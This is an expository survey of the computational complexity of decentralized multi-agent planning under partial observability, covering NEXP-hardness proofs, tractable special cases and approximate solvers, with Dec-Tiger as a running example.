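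### Why the horizon has to be short

The proof needs the horizon to be smaller than the number of states only to place the problem in NEXP. The tiling games meet this condition anyway, because counting the bits takes more states than there are steps to draw them. Allowing longer horizons adds problems to the class, so it cannot make the class easier.

Without the condition, a short input can describe a very long problem. A horizon of a million steps takes only seven digits to write, and with two observations per step, an agent has more than 2⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹ histories. The length of a joint policy would be doubly exponential in the number of digits, so it couldn't be written down in exponential time. The condition prevents this because the input has to list the states one by one, so a long horizon requires a long input.

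Long horizons make even the single-agent problem harder. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding an optimal policy for a fully observed MDP is EXP-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary, with no limit on its size. This settled a question open since the 1987 paper. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that POMDP planning with no final step is undecidable under several standard ways of adding up rewards, so no algorithm can answer every case, however long it runs. The same holds for Dec-POMDPs, since they include POMDPs.

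### Agents who together see everything

The problem does not in general become easier when the agents' observations, put together, always reveal the state. For example, two robots on a grid have this property if each knows its exact location and the state consists of their two locations. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a decentralized Markov decision process (Dec-MDP).

In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete for three or more agents. They took any two-agent Dec-POMDP and added a third agent who sees the whole state but has only one action and affects nothing. Because this agent sees the state, the new problem is a Dec-MDP, and it is as hard as the original. The argument needs a third agent, so for two-agent Dec-MDPs they could show only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and lies in NEXP. They raised the possibility that planning for two agents differs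 significantly from planning for more.

The journal version of 2002, which Robert Givan co-wrote, closed the gap: two agents are enough. The tiling game needed a new design, because neither agent can see the records of how the positions relate, and a Dec-MDP may not hide anything from both agents. Showing those records to the agents before they answer would ruin the game, since they could then fit their answers to the case at hand, like the controller who saw both positions. Bernstein and colleagues therefore changed the order of events:

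1. **Select.** The game picks one bit of each agent's future position at random, along with its value. Each agent sees the bit picked from its partner's position, but not the one picked from its own.
2. **Generate.** The game draws the remaining bits and shows each agent its own position. The state keeps only the two selected bits.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type.
4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats its position bit by bit. The team loses a point if an agent gets its selected bit wrong. From the repeated bits, the game works out how the positions relate, now in full view of both agents.
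5. **Test.** The game applies the tiling conditions to the types named earlier.

This takes 4 log₂ n + 4 steps, which is 12 for a 4 × 4 grid and 44 for a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. An agent that misreports any bit risks a penalty, because it doesn't know which of its bits the game selected. A policy can therefore have an average reward of exactly zero only if both agents repeat their positions truthfully.

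Each agent does know one bit of its partner's position when it names a tile. If that bit differs from the corresponding bit of its own position, the agent knows that the positions are different and may be able to depart from the agreed tiling without penalty. If the bits match, the positions might be the same, and the agent has to answer from a table that both agents share. Neighbouring positions always have a bit in common, because they have the same row number or the same column number. Every pair of neighbours therefore has some chance of coming up when both agents must use the shared table, so an average reward of zero again requires that table to be a consistent tiling.

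## Which simplifications make the problem easier and which do not

Planning stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' pooled observations reveal the state. Other simplifications include settling for less than the best plan, limiting how the agents affect one another, and letting them share what they observe. Some of these move the problem to a much lower complexity class, while others leave it at NEXP. Removing the final step or adding opponents makes the problem even harder.

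### Accepting an approximate answer

In the tiling game, a flawed tiling may lower the team's average score by only a trillionth of a point, so a nearly optimal plan need not solve the puzzle. Larger penalties prevent this. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* uses a version of the game that draws only pairs of equal or adjacent positions. The team earns 1 point if the two tiles fit together and loses a very large number of points if they don't. On a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, there are 3,143,680 equally likely pairs, and the loss is 4,194,304 points.

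If the puzzle has a solution, the best average score is 1. If it has none, every joint policy fails on at least one pair, and that loss outweighs the gains from all the others, so the best average score is below 0. An algorithm that always computed the best average score to within a fixed ε < 1/2 could therefore decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, so this approximation is NEXP-hard.

Half a point is tiny next to a loss of four million, but planning may stay hard even if the error can be a fixed share of the range of rewards. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich et al., 2003) approaches approximation differently, modelling agents as witnesses under the kind of interrogation that Babai, Fortnow and Lund studied. An interrogator can choose questions so that honest witnesses always pass, while witnesses defending a false answer fail a large share of the time, whatever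 they agreed beforehand. A game that paid 1 for passing and 0 for failing would have a best value of 1 if the answer were true and well below 1 if it were false, so even a rough estimate of that value would show which was the case.

Rabinovich and colleagues conclude that approximation cannot lower certain complexity bounds. Their abstract does not specify the complexity class, but Goldman and Zilberstein report that it is NEXP, the same as for the exact problem.

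### Removing the final step

When the problem has no final step, planning is undecidable even for a single agent. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that it remains undecidable if the agent observes nothing and only has to approximate the best long-run average reward, as Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) recount in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*.

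Discounting makes approximation possible again. Suppose each step's reward in Dec-Tiger counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. No step can earn more than 20 points, and both agents can always listen, which earns −2. A team that follows the best 52-step plan and then listens forever therefore ends up within one point of the best possible total. This reduces the endless problem to a finite one, but 52 steps is far beyond the horizons of four or five that exact dynamic programming reached.

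Chatterjee and colleagues found a class of games without a final step for which an algorithm can approximate the value, meaning the long-run average payoff under optimal play. In these games, two opponents see each other's actions and receive the same signals. The games must also satisfy what the paper calls the Doeblin condition, which requires that for every way of playing there is a fixed belief that the players will probably come close to after enough steps, whatever they believed at the start. Even for this class, no algorithm can compute the value exactly.

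Dec-Tiger would fail this condition even if the agents shared everything they heard. The tiger does not move while both agents listen, so a team that starts out certain the tiger is on the left would never come to agree with one that starts out certain it is on the right.

### Setting teams against each other

Goldsmith and Mundhenk also asked whether one team can choose policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. They proved that this question is complete for NEXPᴺᴾ (NEXP with an NP oracle) when the two teams are the same size and have at least two agents each. A machine for this class can guess and check an exponentially long solution, as in NEXP, and can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP problem in a single step.

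The machine guesses the first team's policies and builds a larger game in which those policies are part of the rules. Each state of the new game records everything that has happened so far, so the new game is exponentially larger than the original. The oracle then determines whether the second team has a reply that prevents some member of the first team from getting a positive expected reward.

To prove hardness, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a harder tiling puzzle, which asks for a valid tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of any valid tiling. The first team has to know such a tiling, and the second team defeats it by producing a valid tiling that begins with that row. Two members of each team answer questions about their tiling separately, which exposes a team that is bluffing. A lone player would see both positions asked about and could make its answers fit, so the proof does not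 cover teams of one.

Allen (2015) tried to fill this gap in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, but solved a modified version of the problem. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's definition lets opponents sacrifice their own reward to hurt the first team, while Allen counts only replies from which the opponents also expect a positive reward. This makes the problem NEXPᴺᴾ-complete for teams of any size, including one player against one. Both players now need valid tiles to earn anything, so the game can check one player's answers against the other's. Allen left the original problem open for single players.

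Both papers cover only deterministic policies, although opponents often need to randomise. Neither result applies to Dec-Tiger, where the agents have no opponents.

### Agents that do not affect one another

Planning for a team is hard largely because the policies are long, since they have to cover every observation history. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that the cooperative problem is only NP-complete if each agent must choose its action from its latest observation alone, because such policies are short enough to write down and check quickly. In most problems this restriction lowers the best achievable reward. For example, the best three-step plan for Dec-Tiger, worth 5.19, requires an agent to remember two sounds.

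Some problems lose nothing, because the latest observation already contains everything useful. Goldman and Zilberstein showed that this happens in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, as long as the agent also keeps track of the time, under three conditions:

- **Independent transitions.** The state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes only according to its own agent's actions.
- **Independent observations.** What an agent observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own action.
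- **Joint full observability.** The agents' observations, put together, reveal the whole state.

Two robots trying to meet satisfy all three conditions if each knows its own position and neither can block or push the other. A robot's earlier positions don't help it work out where it is, because it already knows that, or where its partner is, because the partner's movements don't depend on the robot's.

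Each robot's policy is therefore a table with an action for every position and time step. With 100 positions and 20 steps, the table has 2,000 entries, while a policy tree with 100 possible observations per step would have about 10³⁸ nodes. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that the problem is then NP-complete. It is still hard because the reward depends on both robots, so their tables have to be chosen together.

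Dec-Tiger meets none of the three conditions. Either agent can move the tiger by opening a door, which also makes the other agent's next sound uninformative. Even by combining their two sounds, the agents cannot determine where the tiger is.

If the agents are independent but their pooled observations leave part of the state hidden, the complexity is less clear. Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured that agents then need their whole observation histories, and left open whether the problem is in a class lower than NEXP. The problem is at least as hard as a POMDP, which is the special case in which only one agent makes decisions.

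A common goal can make the problem easier still. Suppose that the three conditions hold, every action has the same cost, and the team earns a reward only if it ends in one particular state, such as both rovers being back at their lander. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that this version is P-complete. Each rover can ignore the other and solve its own MDP for the lowest-cost way back, because giving up on the goal never reduces its costs. A rover that arrives early can wait at no cost.

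If there are several possible meeting places, the planner can find the best pair of routes to each and choose the best of these pairs. This is optimal only if neither rover would ever do better by switching destination on the way, as it can when its movements are unreliable. Without independence, Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete even when they are goal-oriented.

In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein examine how much independence between agents is needed to make the problem easier. If transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the problem splits into separate single-agent problems, but if only the rewards are independent, it remains NEXP-complete.

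Allen and Zilberstein found that the problem is also NEXP-complete in two models where the agents interact very little. In one, certain events in one agent's history change the outcomes of some of the other's actions, as when a task cannot succeed until a partner has prepared it. In the other, the agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available, like two people who ignore each other except that they share one rowboat for crossing a stream. In both models, each agent sees its own part of the state exactly and has its own rewards, but one agent's choices can still affect the other's situation, which is all the reduction from the tiling game requires.

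In the model with events, however, the problem drops to NP if the number of dependencies between the agents grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein stress that these are worst-case results, and that specialised methods solve many problems of both kinds in reasonable time.

### Letting the agents communicate

If agents can send one another everything they observe, instantly and without a reward penalty, they share one belief, and a single planner can choose for all of them. The problem is then a POMDP whose actions are the joint actions, called a multiagent POMDP. For a fixed number of agents, the complexity drops from NEXP to PSPACE. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, the problem is an MDP and is P-complete.

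In two-step Dec-Tiger, free communication raises the best value from −4 to about 10.8.

Communication no longer lowers the problem's complexity class when sending a message reduces the agents' reward. Goldman and Zilberstein extend the model so that agents can exchange observations at such a penalty, which means a plan must also specify when to send a message. The penalty can be so large that sending is never worthwhile, so the hardest cases are as hard as without communication. For agents that satisfy the three conditions above, the problem remains NP-complete.

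If the agents' pooled observations reveal the state and all messages carry the same penalty, the agents provably lose nothing by sending only their latest observations. If shorter messages carry a smaller penalty, a robot might do better to send just one of its two coordinates.

In practice a communication link may work only some of the time. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, model this as a semi-decentralized POMDP. Each agent waits a random time before it can next share information, and the distribution of this time can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. Connected agents pool their histories on a common "blackboard", and one policy chooses actions for all of them. The others act on their own memories until they reconnect. Because actions can affect when agents are connected, a plan may give up some immediate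 reward to keep the team in touch.

Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that this model includes ordinary Dec-POMDPs, multiagent POMDPs, communication with a fixed delay and communication that carries a penalty. Because it includes Dec-POMDPs, the general finite-horizon problem is NEXP-hard. They extend a leading exact Dec-POMDP solver to the new model and test it on semi-decentralized versions of four standard problems and on a medical evacuation in which aircraft and boats carry patients to hospitals with restricted communication.

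In Dec-Tiger, even an unreliable communication link can help. Suppose both agents listen once, the link then works with probability p, and the agents can tell whether it does. The best two-step value is about −4 + 14.8p, so a link that works half the time raises it from −4 to 3.4.

### Observations that reveal enough about the state

A single agent in a POMDP also has a history that grows at every step, and planning would be easier if it could forget the older part. In 2022, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi gave a condition under which it can, called observability. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, state it as follows, for all beliefs p and q and some fixed γ > 0:

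‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖p − q‖₁

K is the table that gives the probability of each observation in each state, so Kp is the distribution of observations that an agent with belief p should expect. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The observation distributions expected under two beliefs must therefore differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do.

Informative observations tend to bring different beliefs closer together. In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 while an agent listens. If two listeners start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 that the tiger is on the left, and both hear it there twice, their beliefs become 0.970 and 0.997, so their starting beliefs hardly matter.

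A planner can then treat a short stretch of recent actions and observations as if it were the whole history. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi used this to find ε-optimal plans in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent of the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For size n = 1,000, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰¹ steps for 2ⁿ but still far too many to run.

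The condition is demanding. It fails in the tiger problem as soon as an agent opens a door, because the next sound is pure noise, which makes γ 0. It also requires at least as many observations as states. The Mars rover problem has 256 states, and two rovers with 8 observations each have only 64 joint observations, so the condition would fail even if the rovers shared all their observations.

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition, decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if a decoder that sees only the current observation can guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The method works as follows:

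1. Over enough steps, the decoder is almost certain to have been right at least once. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that it is wrong ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.
2. If the planner knew when the last correct guess occurred, it could ignore everything before that and compute the belief from there.
3. It doesn't know, so it keeps the recent history together with a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess.
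4. It rounds these probabilities to a finite grid and runs dynamic programming over the results.

For any fixed ρ, this gives an ε-optimal plan in quasi-polynomial time. The length of history the planner needs and the exponent of the running time are both proportional to 1/ρ. The result holds even if the belief depends on the entire history.

The condition is also easier to check. A linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

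Single-agent tiger satisfies decodability with ρ = 0.5. After listening, a decoder that goes by the sound is right with probability 0.85, and after a door opens it can still guess at random and be right with probability 0.5. Random guessing always gives ρ = 1/S, where S is the number of states, so the condition can mean little in a small problem. The guarantee is useful only if ρ stays well above 1/S as the problem grows. Also, ρ cannot exceed the number of observations divided by the number of states, so it is at most 1/4 for the rovers even if they pool their observations.

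Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi also argued that no algorithm could do much better than quasi-polynomial time, and Dobson and colleagues extend the bound to decodable POMDPs. The original argument assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, so it no longer establishes the bound after the refutation that Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Agents who share part of what they know

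These results are for one agent, so they apply to a team only if its members share all their observations. Many teams share only some of them. For these teams, Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction that Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013. It introduces a fictitious coordinator who knows only what all the agents know. At each step the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of the agent's private information. Choosing the prescriptions is then a single-agent POMDP.

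The coordinator has fewer prescriptions to choose from when the agents keep less information private. In ordinary Dec-Tiger the agents share nothing, so by the fourth step each agent might have heard any of eight sequences of sounds, and the coordinator has 3⁸ = 6,561 prescriptions per agent to choose from. If the agents learned each other's sounds one step late, only the latest sound would be private, and there would be 3² = 9 prescriptions per agent at every step.

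The same device works for games where agents have different rewards. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, cite earlier work that combines it with observability to compress the shared information in finite-horizon games. Their paper treats discounted games without a final step, in which both the shared and the private information grow forever. They let each agent remember only the last ℓ pieces of each kind, which leaves a game with finitely many states and actions.

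Sang and Maheshwari prove that any equilibrium of this truncated game is an ε-equilibrium of the original, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, even if it remembered everything. The error ε shrinks to zero as ℓ grows. The proof requires the influence of old information to fade. It also requires that the shared information determine the probabilities of the state and of everyone's private information, whatever policies the agents follow.

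Dec-Tiger fails the second requirement. The agents share no information, and the probability that the tiger is on the left and agent 1 has just heard it there is 0.425 if both agents listened but 0.25 if either opened a door. The game would meet the requirement if the agents shared what they heard and did one step late.

Even when the assumptions hold, a longer memory requires much more computation. If an agent's private information is its last five sounds, it has 3³² possible prescriptions, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. For a team, an approximate equilibrium can also be much worse than the best joint policy, as when both agents in Dec-Tiger open the same door without listening.

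### The resulting complexity classes

Unless a row states otherwise, the problem has a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, and all agents share one reward.

| Change to the problem | Resulting class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |
| Pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |
| Best value needed only to within a fixed ε | NEXP-hard | Follows from the payoffs of Goldsmith and Mundhenk; see also *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* |
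| No final step, long-run average reward | Undecidable, even approximately | Madani, Hanks and Condon, cited by Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Two competing teams of two or more | NEXPᴺᴾ-complete | Goldsmith and Mundhenk |
| Competing teams of any size, counting only replies that also benefit the opponents | NEXPᴺᴾ-complete | Allen |
| Agents use only their latest observation | NP-complete | Goldsmith and Mundhenk |
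| Independent transitions and observations, and pooled observations reveal the state | NP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| The same, with one goal state and equal action costs | P-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Only the rewards are independent | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Agents interact only through events | NEXP-complete; in NP if dependencies are few | Allen and Zilberstein |
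| Agents interact only through the available actions | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Free communication | PSPACE-complete; P-complete if pooled observations reveal the state | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Communication at a price | Same as without communication | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Communication some of the time | At least NEXP-hard | Follows from the model of Al-Husseini and colleagues |
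| One agent, decodable observations, ε-optimal plan | Quasi-polynomial time | Dobson and colleagues |

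## Approximation by keeping few plans and looking a few steps ahead

Dec-Tiger and many larger problems have none of the features that make planning easier, so researchers have settled for approximate solutions. One early approach plans forwards and estimates the value of everything after the next step. Another builds policy trees from the last step backwards, like exact dynamic programming, but keeps only a few trees of each length.

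### Planning one step at a time

*Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) applies the forward approach to teams of robots. Its algorithm replaces the full game with a series of Bayesian games, one for each time step. In a Bayesian game, each player acts once and has private information, called its type. All players know how likely each combination of types is, but each sees only its own type. A strategy assigns an action to each type the player might have, and the payoff can depend on everyone's types and actions.

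An agent's type at any step is its observation history so far. The algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Compute the probability of every combination of histories, and the belief about the state that each combination implies. This is possible because the agents' rules for earlier steps are already fixed and every agent knows them.
2. For each combination of histories and each joint action, add the expected reward for this step to an estimate of the rewards that will follow.
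3. Look for the rules, one per agent, that give the highest average total.
4. Have each agent look up the action for its own history, act, and add its new observation to the history.

Emery-Montemerlo's doctoral thesis, *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (2005), develops the method further by having the robots alternate between planning and acting. If every robot runs the same computation on the same inputs, they all arrive at the same rules without communicating. This avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because the probabilities in the first operation already cover everything a teammate may have observed.

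In four-step Dec-Tiger, each agent has 3 possible rules at the first step, 9 at the second, 81 at the third and 6,561 at the fourth. Solving the four Bayesian games by brute force requires comparing about 43 million pairs of rules, while the full game has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. The drawback is that the algorithm fixes the rules for each step before evaluating the next.

The rules it finds are also only locally optimal with respect to the estimate. A quick way to solve a Bayesian game for a team is to improve one agent's rule at a time, holding the others fixed, until no rule changes. In the first step of Dec-Tiger, this method can get stuck at the poor equilibrium in which both agents open the same door. Restarting from several different rules makes this less likely.

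### What QMDP gets wrong

The quality of the plan depends heavily on the estimate of future reward. Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues name QMDP as one heuristic that can supply it. QMDP pretends that the state becomes visible to everyone after the current step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, and V(s′) is the highest total reward a team could earn from s′ onwards if it always saw the state. V is the value function of an MDP, which a computer can find quickly. The payoff for a combination of histories is the average of Q(s, a) over the belief that those histories imply.

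In Dec-Tiger, a team that could always see where the tiger was would open the treasure door at every step and earn 20 each time. QMDP therefore adds 20 for each later step, whatever the agents do now. At the first of four steps, both listening scores −2 + 60 = 58 and both opening the same door scores −15 + 60 = 45, so the agents listen. The best the team can earn on average over the four steps is 4.80.

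The bonus is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agents listen only because opening a door blindly is worse, and the method assigns no value to what they will hear. Suppose the penalty for listening were 8 points per agent instead of 1. Both listening would then score −16, slightly less than the −15 for opening the same door, so a planner using QMDP would open a door blindly at every step. Over three steps, that would average −45. Listening twice and then opening a door only after two matching sounds would average about −26.

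With the normal rewards, both agents listen again at the second step. Each has now heard one sound, but acting on a single sound earns less on average than the −2 for listening.

The mistake comes at the third step. Each agent has heard two sounds, and QMDP favours opening a door after two matching ones. A more realistic heuristic assumes that the agents will pool everything they have heard after this step, though without seeing the state. Researchers call it QPOMDP, because the value of the later steps then comes from a POMDP. The table compares the two heuristics' estimates for the last two steps with the true values:

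| Rule at the third step | QMDP estimate | QPOMDP estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the opposite door after two matching sounds, otherwise listen | 29.2 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Listen, whatever the agent heard | 18.0 | 16.7 | 8.8 |

Opening a door resets the tiger, so at the last step the team has no information about where it is and can only listen. QMDP assumes the team will know the tiger's position, so it expects another 20 points. A planner that uses QMDP earns 3.19 in total, while one that uses QPOMDP earns the optimal 4.80. With three steps, QMDP also leads to the optimal policy, because the team then has no reason to save information for later.

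QPOMDP is still too optimistic, because the agents never pool their sounds. It also takes more computation, because the planner has to solve a POMDP instead of an MDP.

### Merging and dropping histories

The one-step games get larger as play continues. By the tenth step of Dec-Tiger, each agent has 512 possible histories and therefore 3⁵¹² possible rules. Emery-Montemerlo's thesis reduces the number of rules by treating each group of similar histories as a single history.

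Some of these mergers do not make the plan any worse. If both agents have only listened so far, an agent that heard left and then right has the same beliefs about the tiger and about what its partner heard as one that heard right and then left. Only the number of sounds from each side matters, so the 512 histories at the tenth step shrink to 10 types. In the four-step problem, the number of rule pairs to compare falls from about 43 million to 7,380.

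Other mergers lose information because they combine histories that are similar but not equivalent. The agent must then use the same action in situations that call for different ones.

A planner can also drop unlikely histories and rescale the remaining probabilities, but a rare case may greatly affect the expected reward. After two rounds of listening in Dec-Tiger, there is a 3.3% chance that one agent has heard left twice and the other right twice. If they follow the rule of opening a door after two matching sounds, they open different doors and lose 100 points. A planner that dropped this case would estimate an average reward of about 12.9 for the third step, when the true average is 9.2.

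### The robot experiments

Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem small enough to construct the full game for comparison, and on more complex problems inspired by robotics. According to the thesis, the method solved much larger problems than anyone had solved before. The thesis also compares the resulting policies with those for full games and with simpler heuristics.

The thesis then uses the method to control robots in real time in a series of increasingly realistic tag problems, from simulation to trials with physical robots. *Game Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2005) justifies this approach by arguing that noisy sensors and limited communication make close coordination difficult. Running a single-robot planner on each machine ignores how the robots' beliefs about one another affect what they should do.

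The robots in the thesis can also send messages while they act, when the expected gain in performance justifies the bandwidth. Communication makes planning easier too, because once all the robots have shared everything they observed, each has only one possible history, and the next Bayesian game is as small as the first.

### Keeping a fixed number of trees

In the forward method, any inaccuracy in the estimate carries over into the plan. Building trees from the last step backwards avoids this, because the planner has already computed the exact value of every shorter tree against every shorter tree it has kept for the partner. But the exact version of this method runs out of memory after a few steps.

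In 2007, Seuken and Zilberstein, in *Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for DEC-POMDPs*, limited the number of trees directly. Their algorithm keeps at most M trees per agent at each length. For two agents, it lengthens the trees by one step as follows:

1. Build every tree that a backup can make from the M trees kept at the previous length. There are |A| × M^|O| of these per agent.
2. Follow some heuristic policy from the starting distribution up to the step where trees of this length would begin. The policy might act at random, for example, or act as if the state were visible. This gives a belief about the state.
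3. Compute the value of every pair of new trees at that belief, one tree for each agent, and keep the best pair.
4. Repeat with other heuristic policies or other simulated runs until each agent has M trees.

This method keeps only trees that work well together in situations the team is likely to reach, and unlike exact pruning, it needs no linear programs.

The beliefs determine which trees survive. With two steps left in Dec-Tiger, the best pair of trees is:

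| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Best pair of two-step trees | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both listen twice | −4 |
| 0.85 | Both listen, then open right after hearing left and listen after hearing right | 7.9 |
| 0.97 | Both open right, then listen | 15.9 |

The optimal three-step policy uses the tree in the middle row and its mirror image. That tree belongs to the best pair only when the belief is between roughly 0.6 and 0.87. If a heuristic policy has both agents listen once and pools their two sounds, the belief either stays at 0.5 or moves to 0.97 or 0.03, so it never falls in that range. A single source of beliefs can therefore miss a tree that the optimal policy uses. To make this less likely, Seuken and Zilberstein use a set of heuristics, and a planner can also keep second-best pairs or allow more trees.

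With M fixed, every step takes the same amount of work, so time and memory grow only linearly with the horizon. In Dec-Tiger with M = 3, each backup creates 3 × 3² = 27 trees per agent, and the planner computes 2 × 27² = 1,458 values, or about 1.5 million over a thousand steps. Each agent can store the finished plan with at most three nodes per step, because longer trees share the shorter ones.

Seuken and Zilberstein point out that the other approximate algorithms of the time could not handle horizons longer than 10. But their own algorithm doesn't show how far its plan is from the best one, and the loss can be large if the heuristics miss an important belief.

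### The remaining cost of observations

Limiting the number of trees doesn't remove the exponent |O|. In the Mars rover problem, with six actions and eight observations, a backup with M = 3 creates 6 × 3⁸ = 39,366 trees per agent. Evaluating every pair in all 256 states produces about 400 billion values for each step of the horizon, or over 3 terabytes at eight bytes each.

In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2007) reduced this computation from exponential to polynomial. Their planner builds new trees using only a limited number of the most likely observations, then fills in the branches for the others. With two observations instead of eight, the rover backup creates 6 × 3² = 54 trees per agent, and the number of values falls to about 750,000. They also bounded the error this shortcut introduces, but the bound doesn't cover the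 loss from keeping only M trees.

Leaving out observations works best when a few of them account for most of the probability. If eight observations are equally likely, two of them cover only a quarter of the cases. In 2008, Alan Carlin and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed merging observations when doing so loses little value, so that a rare but important observation can keep its own branch.

Another way to save work is to construct good trees directly for each belief instead of listing them all, as Feng Wu, Zilberstein and Xiaoping Chen did in 2010. Once the planner has fixed a belief and a joint action, it only has to decide which of the M kept trees each agent should follow after each observation. This is again a Bayesian game for a team, with the latest observation as the type and the kept trees as the possible moves. A rover has 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to assign three trees to eight observations.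 If its partner's assignment is fixed, however, the planner can choose the best tree for each observation separately, which takes only 8 × 3 = 24 comparisons. Alternating between the agents in this way is fast but, as in the forward method, may stop at a local optimum.

Some approximate algorithms could already solve significantly larger problems, but Seuken and Zilberstein (2008) still called scalability a major research challenge in *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty*.

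### Approximations with an error bound

Memory-bounded dynamic programming is also designed for teams, since "the best pair of trees" has no single meaning when the agents' rewards differ.

Kumar and Zilberstein (2009), in *Dynamic Programming Approximations for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, developed approximations with bounded error for POSGs and Dec-POMDPs. They report that these let POSG algorithms scale up by several orders of magnitude and still produce useful policies on a number of test problems. Even a gain that large may not allow many extra steps of planning. In Dec-Tiger, for example, going from three steps to four multiplies the number of joint policies by 43 million.

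A basic way to get such a bound is to loosen the exact pruning test, which deletes only trees that are very weakly dominated. The loosened test also deletes a tree if the value of the mixture that replaces it is up to ε lower.

For a team, each deletion then lowers the best achievable value by at most ε. An agent uses only one tree of a given length in any one play of the game, so replacing the deleted tree with the mixture lowers the value at most once, by at most ε. After D deletions, the best remaining joint policy has a value of at least V(π*) − Dε. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 deletions, the loss is at most one point.

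When the agents' rewards differ, the same argument shows that an equilibrium of the pruned game is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. An agent could gain by switching to a deleted tree, but by no more than the sum of the errors from its own deletions. As with exact pruning, the pruned game may lack some of the original game's equilibria, including ones that every agent would prefer.

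The bound has to hold for every belief about the partner, however unlikely, which limits how much the planner can delete. In Dec-Tiger, exact pruning keeps the two-step tree "listen, then open the door the sound came from" because it beats every other tree by 17.5 points at one very unlikely belief. A loosened test would need an ε of at least 17.5 to remove it, in a problem where the best three-step plan is worth 5.19. Memory-bounded dynamic programming can drop the tree because it never evaluates plans at that belief, but for the same reason it has no such bound.

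### The methods that overtook them

These algorithms are now mainly of historical interest, though later solvers reuse their parts. Some exact solvers also move forward through one-step Bayesian games, but they keep several partial plans and can return to an earlier step if a choice turns out badly. This requires an estimate that never falls below the true value. QMDP and QPOMDP both provide one, because seeing the state or pooling observations never lowers the best value a team can achieve.

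Other solvers treat the occupancy state (the probability distribution over hidden states and all agents' histories) as the state of one large MDP. The planner can then use the value computed for one occupancy state to estimate the values of others. It can therefore plan over long horizons and still measure how far its plan might be from optimal, which memory-bounded dynamic programming could not do.

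In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) trace a related line of work in reinforcement learning to the "recently rediscovered insight" that a team can coordinate through common knowledge. The robots of 2004 already relied on this when each computed the same rules for the whole team. Sokota and colleagues report that algorithms based on the idea can find optimal joint policies in small common-payoff games. The Bayesian action decoder combines the idea with deep reinforcement learning.

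## Heuristic search over joint policies

The forward planner of Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues fixes its rules for each step before planning the next, so it cannot undo a bad choice. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012; first published in 2005), in *MAA\**, removed this limitation with multi-agent A*, which keeps the alternatives it has passed over and returns to them when they look more promising. The algorithm adapts A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

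### Extending the most promising partial policy

A partial policy consists of rules for all the agents that cover only the first t steps. Multi-agent A* gives each partial policy φ a score:

F(φ) = V(φ) + H(φ)

V(φ) is the expected reward over the steps that φ covers, which the planner can calculate exactly. H(φ) is an estimate of the most the team could earn in the remaining steps. The search works as follows:

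1. List every joint action for the first step, with its score.
2. Take the partial policy with the highest score off the list.
3. If it covers the whole horizon, return it. Otherwise, extend it by one step in every possible way and add the results to the list with their scores.
4. Go back to step 2.

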